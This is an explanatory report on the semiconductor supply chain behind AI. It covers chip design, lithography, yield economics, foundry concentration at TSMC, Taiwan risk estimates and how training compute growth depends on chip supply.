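# How AI progress and industrial policy depend on semiconductor supply

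## How AI chips are made and who makes them

Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model and running it for users both take a very large amount of arithmetic, which companies do on thousands of specialised computer chips at a time in data centres. Only a few companies in a few countries can make these chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) lists advanced chips and chipmaking equipment among the geographically concentrated supplies on which AI depends. In *Why Experts Are Calling for a New Strategy* (Lowry, 2024), Liesl Folks, who chaired a US National Academies committee on the military's access to chips, says that AI chips are likely to come from American designers and Taiwanese factories.

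If AI progress closely follows the supply of chips, a shortage in this narrow supply chain slows it, and a government that can block or rebuild part of the chain can influence who builds AI. But if developers can work around a shortage, the laws and public money now aimed at chips will achieve less than their backers expect. Which of these is true depends on some facts about how chips are made.

### Why AI runs on parallel chips

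A chip is a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, carrying electronic circuits made mainly of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. A neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots, is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Running it mostly means multiplying grids of these weights (matrices) by other grids that represent the text or image being processed. Each entry in the resulting grid is a sum of products that can be computed independently of the other entries, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can work on thousands of entries at once. A laptop's main processor is poorly suited to this work because it has only a handful of powerful cores, each working through its instructions more or less in order.

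An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI requires. Grunewald and Phenicie describe two main types in *How AI Chips Are Made*. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which the American company Nvidia sells, began as chips for drawing images, a task that also requires a lot of parallel arithmetic. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are designed more narrowly for neural network operations. The usual unit of work for both is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that can have a fractional part. "Compute" means the amount of such calculation that an AI system uses or has available.

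Even a chip that calculates quickly has to wait if its memory delivers numbers slowly. Multiplying a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights by a single column of 4,096 numbers takes about 34 million operations. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022 that is still the industry's yardstick, can in principle do them in about 17 billionths of a second. But the weights take up some 17 megabytes even at one byte each, and the H100's memory needs about 5 millionths of a second to deliver them, roughly 300 times as long. Operators narrow the gap by processing many users' requests together, so that each weight is used in many calculations once it arrives. That doesn't help with the stored record of each conversation, because the record belongs to one user and the chip has to read it again for every new piece of text it produces.

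AI chip designers put high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. HBM is a stack of memory chips joined by vertical connections through the silicon, and it delivers data far faster than the separate memory modules in an ordinary computer.

### From design to wafer

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or AMD, both American, design an accelerator from a list of requirements. They decide how to divide the circuit into parts, design some of the parts and license others, and write an abstract description of the logic. Electronic design automation software then turns the description into a physical layout, stored as a set of files that give the position of every feature on the chip. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA lead the market for this software.

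Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie, but that time may be falling. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports that OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom spent nine months on OpenAI's first accelerator, from initial design to the handover for manufacturing. OpenAI believes no advanced chip of this kind has been developed faster.

The files go to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Most AI chip designers don't own a fab, so they hire a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The largest foundry by far is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Designers choose a foundry early because their engineers design for one manufacturing process and need the foundry's technical rules for it.

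Each generation of process is called a node, and names such as "3 nanometre" are labels for nodes, not measurements. Decades ago the number roughly matched the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current. It stopped matching around the turn of the century, but companies kept lowering it with each generation. On today's "3 nanometre" chips, neighbouring gates are more than 40 nanometres apart. Labels also differ between companies. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) counts Intel's Panther Lake processor as a 2 nanometre product, while Intel calls the process 18A. Within one company, a lower number normally means denser transistors, and so more arithmetic from the same area and power.

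The leading edge is the newest node in volume production, which in 2026 is 2 nanometre. Only TSMC, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States have reached it. Accelerators tend to use slightly older nodes. In 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's main GPUs used variants of TSMC's 4 nanometre process, Amazon's Trainium2 used 5 nanometre, and the newest Google and AMD designs used 3 nanometre.

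Besides the design files, a fab needs wafers, masks, chemicals and machines. Wafers are polished discs of extremely pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across, sliced from crystals. The two largest suppliers are the Japanese companies Shin-Etsu and Sumco. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, like a stencil. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the equipment that adds material to the wafer and removes it.

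The fab then builds the chip upwards in layers. *Strategic report*, from the 2025 annual report of the Dutch machine maker ASML, divides the making of each layer into seven steps. The fab deposits a film of material on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the coating. The fab bakes and develops the resist to fix the pattern and open gaps in the coating, then uses reactive gases to etch away the material under the gaps. It bombards the silicon with ions wherever the electrical properties need to change. Finally, it strips off the remaining resist before starting the next layer. The lower layers form the transistors, and the upper ones form the metal wiring between them.

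Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and a speck of dust or a slight misalignment at any of them can ruin it. Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is lowest for large chips. If flaws fall at random, with an average of one per ten square centimetres, about 90% of chips with an area of one square centimetre will have none, but only about 45% of chips with an area of eight square centimetres, roughly the size of an H100's processor. Designers reduce the loss by including spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones.

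ASML says that turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months. Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips is somewhat shorter, with the processor made about 16 weeks before the product ships.

### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Lithography decides how small the features on a chip can be. The governing rule, the Rayleigh criterion, is

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

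The numerical aperture measures how much light the machine's optics gather and focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process, and it cannot physically fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. A chipmaker who wants finer features can therefore use light of a shorter wavelength or optics with a higher numerical aperture.

The older technology, deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, uses light of 193 nanometres in its most advanced form. A film of water between lens and wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, and at the limiting k₁ the formula gives lines about 36 nanometres wide. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nanometres. With the standard aperture of 0.33 the limit drops to about 10 nanometres, and with the 0.55 of ASML's newest machines to about 6. (None of these machines can print a 3 nanometre line, whatever the node's name.)

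ASML uses tin to make light at 13.5 nanometres because no lamp or ordinary laser gives usable light at that wavelength. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin through a chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a far stronger one turns the disc into a plasma at about 500,000 kelvin, which gives off EUV light. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second. ASML is now doubling the number of droplets to get more light, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*.

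Glass and most other materials absorb EUV light, as do all gases, so ASML's machines direct it to the wafer with mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses in air. Each mirror has more than 100 layers chosen to reflect this one wavelength, and its surface is smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. The German company Zeiss makes the optics, and TRUMPF, also German, makes the laser. ASML is the only company that sells complete EUV machines, but it could not build them without these suppliers.

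DUV machines still print most of the layers in most chips. Chipmakers keep EUV for the finest layers, though DUV can print those too, up to a point, through multiple patterning. The fab splits a dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and prints them in turn, each shifted slightly to fall between the lines of the last. TSMC made its first "7 nanometre" chips this way in 2018. But every extra pass needs its own mask, coating and etching, which takes up machine time, and the passes have to line up to within a few nanometres, so costs rise and yield falls. Both problems get worse at each finer node because the pattern needs more passes. ASML's annual report likewise credits EUV with fewer masks, fewer steps and better yield. ASML profits when customers move to EUV, but it also sells the DUV machines.

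### From wafer to data centre

A finished wafer usually goes to another plant, which cuts it into separate chips, or dies, and tests them. The next stage is packaging, which in most electronics does little more than protect the die and connect it to a circuit board. AI chips need advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory densely in a single unit. TSMC's version, called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places them side by side on a slice of silicon with very fine wiring. HotHardware's *TSMC Candidly Explains Why It Can't Keep Up* notes that large GPUs could hardly reach their memory speeds without it. Advanced packaging also gets around the limit on die size, because two moderate-sized dies side by side can work as one large processor.

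A film that Nvidia showed in Taipei in May 2025, transcribed in *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025*, follows one of the company's Blackwell chips through production. TSMC makes the dies. TSMC, the Taiwanese company SPIL and the American company Amkor then attach them to wafers of wiring. Each wafer holds 32 dies and 128 stacks of HBM, enough for 16 accelerators with two dies and eight memory stacks each. KYEC, a Taiwanese testing company, keeps the packaged chips in ovens at 125 degrees Celsius for several hours. Foxconn's robots mount them on circuit boards with more than 10,000 other components. Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Dell and other manufacturers assemble the boards into racks. Each rack contains 72 accelerators and two miles of copper cable, and weighs 1.8 tonnes.

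SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron are the only significant makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI chips. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* lists all three as suppliers. They have to deliver the memory before packaging begins, which Epoch AI estimates is about eight weeks before shipment.

The racks then need a building with enough electricity and, for the newest models, liquid cooling. Installation times vary and few companies publish them, but Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts useful work about three months after it is sold. Including a year of design and up to six months of manufacturing, a new accelerator takes nearly two years to go from first plans to a working data centre, even without delays. A repeat order of an existing design skips the year of design, but the supplies to make it may be slow to arrive. Nvidia reports that it has at times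 waited more than 12 months for supplies.

### Market shares

Published market shares measure different things. Counterpoint Research ranks foundries by revenue from all chips, including cheap ones made on old processes, so its figure for TSMC, 73% in the second quarter of 2026, understates the company's position in AI. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gave a similar share for the same quarter, 72.5%. For memory, Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows that SK Hynix's share of HBM was 64% in mid-2025 and fell over the next half year. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares accelerators by converting each into the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed, which ignores differences in memory.

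| Market | Date | Shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 2025 | ASML (Netherlands) 100% | ASML |
| Foundry revenue, all nodes | Q3 2026 | TSMC (Taiwan) 75%, Samsung (South Korea) 6%, SMIC (China) 5% | Counterpoint Research |
| Production at advanced nodes | 2025 | TSMC about 90% | Epoch AI |
| HBM | Q2 2026 | SK Hynix (South Korea) 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron (US) 18% | Counterpoint Research |
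| Accelerators shipped, by arithmetic speed | Q4 2025 | Nvidia (US) 65.5%, Google (US) about 22%, AMD (US) 5%, Amazon (US) 5%, Huawei (China) 3% | Voronoi |
| Ownership of AI compute | Q4 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (all US) 71% together | Epoch AI |

The table has no row for CoWoS because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI judges that TSMC essentially controls CoWoS, although according to the Blackwell film, SPIL and Amkor do some of the work.

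A chip company's factories also aren't always in its home country. In October 2025 Taiwan's TSMC produced the first Blackwell wafer made in the United States at its plant in Phoenix, Arizona, and NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* lists 4, 3 and 2 nanometre chips among the plant's future products.

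## Why so few companies can make advanced chips

A company with a new accelerator design has very few manufacturers to choose from. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*, TSMC's 3, 4 and 5 nanometre processes face no competition from Intel and only a little from Samsung. A leading-edge fab costs billions of dollars before it sells any chips. Many of the first chips it makes on a new process are faulty, and its engineers find the causes largely by making more chips. The company with the most customers can therefore spread its costs over more chips and learn faster, which tends to attract more customers.

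### The rising cost of a fab

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast, now known as Moore's law, to a doubling every two years, and chipmakers roughly kept to that pace for decades. Conversable Economist (2025) describes a lesser-known companion, Rock's law, which Moore credited to Arthur Rock, an investor on Intel's board. It holds that the cost of a fab also rises exponentially, doubling about every four years.

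Fab costs have fit Rock's law fairly well. A post on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, says a fab cost about $4 million around 1970 and a modern one costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more. It gives projected costs of $15 billion for each of two Intel fabs in Arizona and $25 billion for Samsung's in Texas. Going from $4 million to $20 billion takes a little over twelve doublings, or one every four and a half years. Even after inflation, the increase is more than 600-fold.

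Much of the money goes on machines. ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, prices one of ASML's newest EUV machines at more than $400 million. Even TSMC plans to wait until 2030 to use them, when its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects the cost to suit volume production, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn of his October 2026 call with investors.

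An owner has to pay for all this whether or not the fab has orders. If the owner of a $20 billion fab wants the money back over five years, the building and machines add about $8,300 to the cost of each wafer at 40,000 wafers a month. At 20,000 a month they add about $16,700, which is close to the full price of a wafer on some of TSMC's advanced processes. A newcomer with half the orders would have to charge far more or lose money on every wafer.

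Most companies that once made advanced chips have stopped. In the early 2000s, when the leading edge was 130 nanometre, about two dozen companies could make logic chips at that level. (Logic chips do calculations, while memory chips store data.) Texas Instruments stopped developing its own advanced processes in 2007. AMD handed its factories to a new company, GlobalFoundries, in 2009. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its factories in 2015, and three years later GlobalFoundries gave up on 7 nanometre. That left TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Dropping out can be good business, since many products don't need the newest transistors. A company can do well by buying an older factory second-hand, according to EmbeddedRelated.

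Newer nodes have also become less attractive to customers. For decades each node made transistors cheaper, so nearly every customer eventually moved to it. An analysis by Milind Shah of Google, reported in 3DTested's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, found that the cost per transistor stopped falling at the 28-nanometre node, which TSMC brought into mass production around 2012. If that is right, customers who move to a newer node now pay for speed, density and lower power use, and fewer products justify the price.

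### What defects do to the cost of a large chip

The processor in Nvidia's H100 is a good example of how much yield matters, because its area of 814 square millimetres is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

candidates = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A the area of the die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die, and the second takes off the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 millimetre wafer this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 candidates.

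If defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of dies with no defect at all is

Y = exp(−A × D)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 28 of the 63 candidates are good. With 0.3, only about 5 are.

TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but Epoch AI estimates that a wafer made with a process closely related to the H100's sells for $17,000. The table divides that price by the number of good dies per wafer, and does the same for dies of 100 square millimetres, about the size of an iPhone's main processor.

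| Defects per cm² | Good dies of 814 mm² | Cost of each | Good dies of 100 mm² | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | $270 | 640 | $27 |
| 0.1 | 28 | $610 | 579 | $29 |
| 0.3 | 5 | $3,400 | 474 | $36 |

Tripling the defects raises the cost of the small die by about a fifth and the cost of the large one more than fivefold. A new process usually starts with many defects, so it suits phone processors long before it suits large AI chips.

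The formula underestimates how many large dies are usable. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without defects than random scatter would. Large chips also have spare circuits, so designers can sell many dies that are partly defective. The H100's processor has 144 main processing blocks, but Nvidia sells its top version with 132 switched on, so a die with a few defective blocks can still become a full-price product, and one with more can become a cheaper model.

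For Nvidia's newer B200, which has two dies of about 800 square millimetres, Epoch AI assumes a yield between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%. At 60% and $17,000 a wafer, the two dies together cost just under $900. That matches Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, which also cites selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000. Even at five good dies a wafer, the pair would cost $6,800, still a small part of the price, so Nvidia could survive a very low yield financially. The greater harm would be to output, because Nvidia would need more than five times as many wafers to make the same number of accelerators.

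### Learning by doing

Engineers raise yield by studying what went wrong in past production, so a company's experience is worth money. Economists call this learning by doing. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of output can be faulty early in a chip's production, and under 10% later.

They wanted to know how fast costs fall with experience, and whether companies also learn from their rivals' production. Their data covered seven generations of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, from 1974 to 1992. For each quarter they had the average price and the shipments of each of 32 companies. They had no figures for costs, so they inferred them by assuming that each company chooses how much to make, knowing that extra output lowers the market price (economists call this Cournot competition). Under that assumption

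cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ 1.8)

where 1.8 is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, a value they took from earlier estimates. A company with 18% of the market and a price of $10 would have a cost of $9. Strictly, this is the cost of making one more chip minus the value of what the company learns from making it, so a company can sensibly sell a new chip at a loss.

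Irwin and Klenow then compared these costs with each company's experience, which they defined as its own past output plus some fraction of other companies' output. On average, costs fell by about 20% each time experience doubled, though estimates for individual chips ranged from 10% to 27%. A chip made by another company added about 0.3 times as much experience as one made in-house, and it made little difference whether the other company was domestic or foreign. Japanese companies, which many Americans feared at the time, learned no faster than others.

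With these numbers, a leader has a real but limited cost advantage. A company that had made four times as many chips as its only rival would have 36% lower costs if neither learned from the other. With the spillover of 0.3, its costs would be only about 19% lower.

Memory chips from the 1980s are an imperfect guide to today's foundries, and the results depend on the assumption about competition. A later DRAM study, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found smaller learning effects after accounting for companies making several products at once. But *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) used foundry data from 2004 to 2019 and found a similar learning rate, about 22%.

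If experience with one generation of chips didn't help with the next, a newcomer could skip the current node and start level with everyone else on the following one. Irwin and Klenow found only weak carry-over between generations, significant in two of the seven. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found it throughout the generations of another type of memory chip, the EPROM, and Goldberg and colleagues found substantial learning across technologies within a foundry. The foundry result is the closest to TSMC's business, and it suggests that TSMC starts each node ahead.

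*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the gains from experience to deliberate work on yield rather than to production volume alone. It also finds that some knowledge is lost when a company moves a new process away from the plant that developed it. A government or company that pays for a new fab therefore still has to repeat some of the learning.

Even TSMC earns less on a new process at first. *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) attributes a 1.3 percentage point fall in the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to growing shipments of 2 nanometre chips. The margin was still 66.4%, so TSMC can easily afford the lower early earnings.

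### From military orders to the foundry

Chipmakers need customers who will buy chips while they are still expensive. In 1962 the US government bought practically every chip that American companies made, at about $50 each, mainly for missiles and spacecraft. By 1968 the average price had fallen below $3, and other customers were buying nearly two-thirds of the output.

In the 1970s and 1980s, most chip companies designed and made their own products. As fabs grew more expensive, start-ups could seldom afford one and had to rent spare capacity from larger companies that might compete with them. Two American computer scientists, Carver Mead and Lynn Conway, developed simplified design rules that let engineers lay out a chip without knowing every detail of the manufacturing process. MOSIS, a service with US military funding, showed that outside fabs could make such designs.

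Taiwan's government began acquiring chip technology in 1976, when its Industrial Technology Research Institute licensed a process from the American company RCA. In 1987 the government backed a new company, TSMC, under Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive who was running the institute. The state provided about 48% of the starting capital. The Dutch company Philips took a stake of roughly 28% and contributed technology and licences, and the government pressed wealthy Taiwanese to supply most of the rest. This mix of public money and foreign knowledge is typical. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

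TSMC was set up to make only other companies' chips, so customers could show it their plans without helping a competitor. The arrangement also made economic sense because dozens of designers, none of whom could fill a fab alone, could fill one together, and TSMC's engineers learned from all their products. Companies such as Nvidia, founded in 1993, could put their money into design instead of a fab.

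Intel designed and manufactured its own chips. For a long time it had the best manufacturing process in the world, and it sold enough chips to pay for it because most PCs used its processors. Then phones created an even larger market. Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive when Apple was planning the first iPhone, said in 2013 that he had turned down the chance to make the phone's processor because Apple's price was below Intel's forecast of the cost. He said the forecast was wrong and the volume turned out to be a hundred times what anyone had expected. From 2014, much of that volume went to TSMC.

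Intel's lead ended with its 10 nanometre process, which was about as dense as TSMC's 7 nanometre process. Intel tried to increase density unusually sharply using older DUV lithography and many extra passes, and yields were poor. It had planned to start volume production around 2016 but did so only in 2019, a year after TSMC began making 7 nanometre chips. Intel has since returned to the leading edge with its 18A process, but TSMC has kept most of the outside customers.

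### How AI came to pay for the frontier

AI researchers at first relied on chips that other people's purchases had made affordable. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of AI, on two Nvidia graphics cards designed for computer games. TSMC had made the processors on its 40-nanometre process. Nvidia still earned more from gaming than from data centres in the financial year that ended in January 2022.

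Phone sales helped AI by paying for new manufacturing processes. TSMC was making iPhone processors at 7 nanometres in 2018, and Nvidia's A100, the main AI chip of its generation, followed in 2020. iPhone processors moved to 5 nanometres in 2020, and Nvidia's H100 used a refined version of that process in 2022. At 3 nanometres, iPhone processors came in 2023 and large accelerators in 2025. Each time, phone buyers had paid for about two years of production before the large AI chips arrived, and by then TSMC had reduced the defects that affect large chips most.

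TSMC's revenue has since shifted from smartphones toward high-performance computing. In 2020, smartphones brought in 48% of revenue and high-performance computing 33%. For the second quarter of 2026, TSMC (2026) reported 22% from smartphones and 66% from high-performance computing.

TSMC's 66% category includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers as well as AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, up from 7% the year before, and Apple alone probably used more 3 nanometre wafers than all four combined. The 10% somewhat understates AI's share because it excludes other companies' accelerators and the ordinary processors and networking chips that AI data centres also need. Still, most leading-edge wafers in 2025 went to products other than AI accelerators.

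AI probably influences new construction more than its share of current wafers would suggest. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, and Wei told investors that nearly 25 construction projects were under way. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* argues that without AI, further progress at the leading edge would have been much more limited once transistors stopped getting cheaper.

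The B200's costs give some support to that view. Its two logic dies cost about $900 in a product that sells for at least $30,000, so even a doubling of the wafer price would add only 3% to the accelerator's price. AI companies can pay higher wafer prices more easily than almost any other buyer, while phone makers are much less able to absorb them. TrendForce cites reports that a 2 nanometre wafer costs around $30,000, compared with $20,000 to $27,000 for 3 nanometre, and Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* describes further rises of roughly 5% to 10% in the second half of 2026.

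### Exposure to Taiwan

The economics that favour one large producer have also concentrated much of the world's advanced production in Taiwan, which China claims as its own. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that Taiwan had 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips in 2024. Epoch AI's higher figure of about 90% is for TSMC, including its plants abroad. AI depends on Taiwan more than the 62% suggests, because TSMC makes the main accelerators for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

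Bloomberg Economics estimates that an interruption caused by a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output. A Chinese blockade without a war would cost 5.3%, or nearly $6 trillion on the same base. In the war, output would fall by 11% in China, 6.6% in the United States and 23% in South Korea. Bloomberg considers both events unlikely in the near term.

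The blockade figure is the better guide to the value of Taiwan's chips, since most of the loss in that scenario comes from missing semiconductors. The war figure also includes losses from a complete halt to US-China trade, tariffs of 50% between China and American allies, closed shipping routes and a financial shock similar in scale to the one after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

Both figures rest on Bloomberg's strong assumption that production of everything containing chips falls about as much as the chip supply, because a car or phone that lacks one part can't leave the factory. Under the blockade, this means a 60% cut in production of advanced electronics and a 30% cut for goods with simpler chips, such as cars. Manufacturers might do better by drawing on stockpiles or saving scarce chips for their most valuable products. They might also do worse, and Bloomberg estimates that a war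 would cost more than 15% of world output if every industry that depends on chips stopped completely.

Bloomberg also assumes that the crisis lasts a full year in both scenarios, to make them comparable, although it thinks a war would more plausibly last a few months and a blockade would end much sooner than a year. Other choices could instead make the war estimate too low. It leaves out shortages of Chinese minerals and magnets, assumes that the fighting stays in the region and never becomes nuclear, and may understate the damage to stock markets, where investors have bet heavily on AI. An earlier Bloomberg estimate, in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, came to about $10 trillion, but it used similar methods and so adds little independent support.

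TSMC's building plans will reduce this exposure only slowly. Its second Arizona fab should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than the company had planned. But TSMC intends to build 13 plants in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad.

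## How much AI progress depends on chip supply

TSMC is building so many plants largely because AI companies expect more chips to give them better models, and experience so far supports that expectation. But longer training runs and better methods have also improved models, and AI systems now do part of the research, so it is hard to say how much a chip shortage would slow progress.

### The arithmetic of a training run

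A company trains a large model by running thousands of chips together for weeks or months. The amount of calculation they do is

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A chip's peak speed is the most operations it can do each second. Utilisation is the share of that peak used for useful training calculations. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and parts fail.

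Suppose a company has 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is about what an H100 manages with 16-bit numbers. It runs them at 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A company with half as many chips could do the same calculation in 200 days. If engineers raised utilisation to 50%, a company would need only 80,000 chips to finish in 100 days. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At 40% utilisation, it could finish the calculation in less than a week.

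### What more compute buys

Researchers predict the benefit of a larger training run with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many smaller runs. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 language models of different sizes:

L = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss a perfect model would still have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the extra loss from too few weights and too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, and the exponents a and b at 0.34 and 0.28.

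Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with N weights trained on D tokens needs roughly 6 × N × D operations. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer with a fixed amount of compute does best with about 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, the 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the example would be enough to train a model with 1.7 trillion weights on 34 trillion tokens. Its loss would be about 1.79 according to the loss formula, and ten times the compute would lower it to about 1.76.

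The total loss falls only slightly because most of it is the 1.69 that no model can remove. The removable part falls by 29%, from 0.095 to 0.067, and another tenfold increase in compute would remove a similar percentage of what is left. Developers who rely on scale alone therefore have to keep multiplying their compute, which is the main reason their demand for chips grows so quickly.

Loss is an average over a huge amount of text, and the formula doesn't predict which abilities come with a lower loss. A lower loss could mean that the model has become slightly better at guessing everything, or that it has learned to do something entirely new. The largest models in the 2022 experiments had around 16 billion weights, so applying the formula to a model with 1.7 trillion means extrapolating a hundredfold. The formula also assumes that developers can find enough good text they haven't already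 used. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that now uses a good deal of compute, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

### Training, experiments and users

AI companies need chips to test ideas as well as to train finished models, and most of those tests never lead to a product. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that final runs were a small share of research and development spending on compute at all three companies it covers. Two of them are the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, whose spending Epoch AI took from the documents for their January 2026 stock market listings. These spending figures probably overstate the share of actual computation that goes into experiments, because chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a final run.

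The third use is serving users. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, a third of what training on one takes. Serving has therefore taken as much arithmetic as training once the model has produced three times as many tokens as it trained on. For the model in the example, that is about 100 trillion tokens, which a billion people using 1,000 tokens a day each would reach in 100 days. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than Hoffmann and colleagues' formula recommends, because a smaller model needs less arithmetic for each answer, and over many answers this can save more than the extra training adds.

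These uses compete for the same chips, but serving customers brings in the revenue that pays for research, and a company can move chips between uses when supplies are short. In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A company that spends this much could protect its next training run from a moderate shortage by limiting customers' use, though it would lose sales, while a smaller developer has fewer chips to move.

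### Where the growth in compute came from

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, so each dollar buys about 43% more compute than it did a year earlier. That is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Measured on a logarithmic scale, because the two factors multiply, higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth in compute.

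Some of the money bought more chips and some of it kept them running for longer. In a breakdown of training runs since 2018, Epoch AI separated the two:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the three combined |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in each run | 1.69× | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | about 27% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly for the same period, because Epoch AI lacked some figures for some models. Utilisation may also have improved by about 10% a year, but Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models.

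Developers can't keep lengthening training runs for many more years. A company that trains for many months risks falling behind a competitor that starts later with newer chips and better methods. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months and that frontier developers will reach it around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. It also estimates that run length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that growth stopped and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. To maintain fivefold growth, developers would need even more chips, or faster ones.

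Chip sales are growing more slowly than even the lower rate. Epoch AI finds that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the computing power behind the largest runs grows 3.6-fold a year while sales grow 2.5-fold, the share of new chips those runs need rises by more than 40% a year. The leading developers can manage that for a while by outbidding others or moving chips from other uses. Eventually the largest runs can grow no faster than the supply of chips, and the growth of that supply depends on how quickly manufacturers overcome their own shortages.

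### How fast the chips improve

Better chips increase the supply of compute even when factories make the same number of them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures the improvement in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025.

| Property | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 1.43 years |
| Speed with 32-bit numbers | 1.67 years |
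| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 years |
| Price at release | 5.03 years |
| Power consumption | about 15 years |

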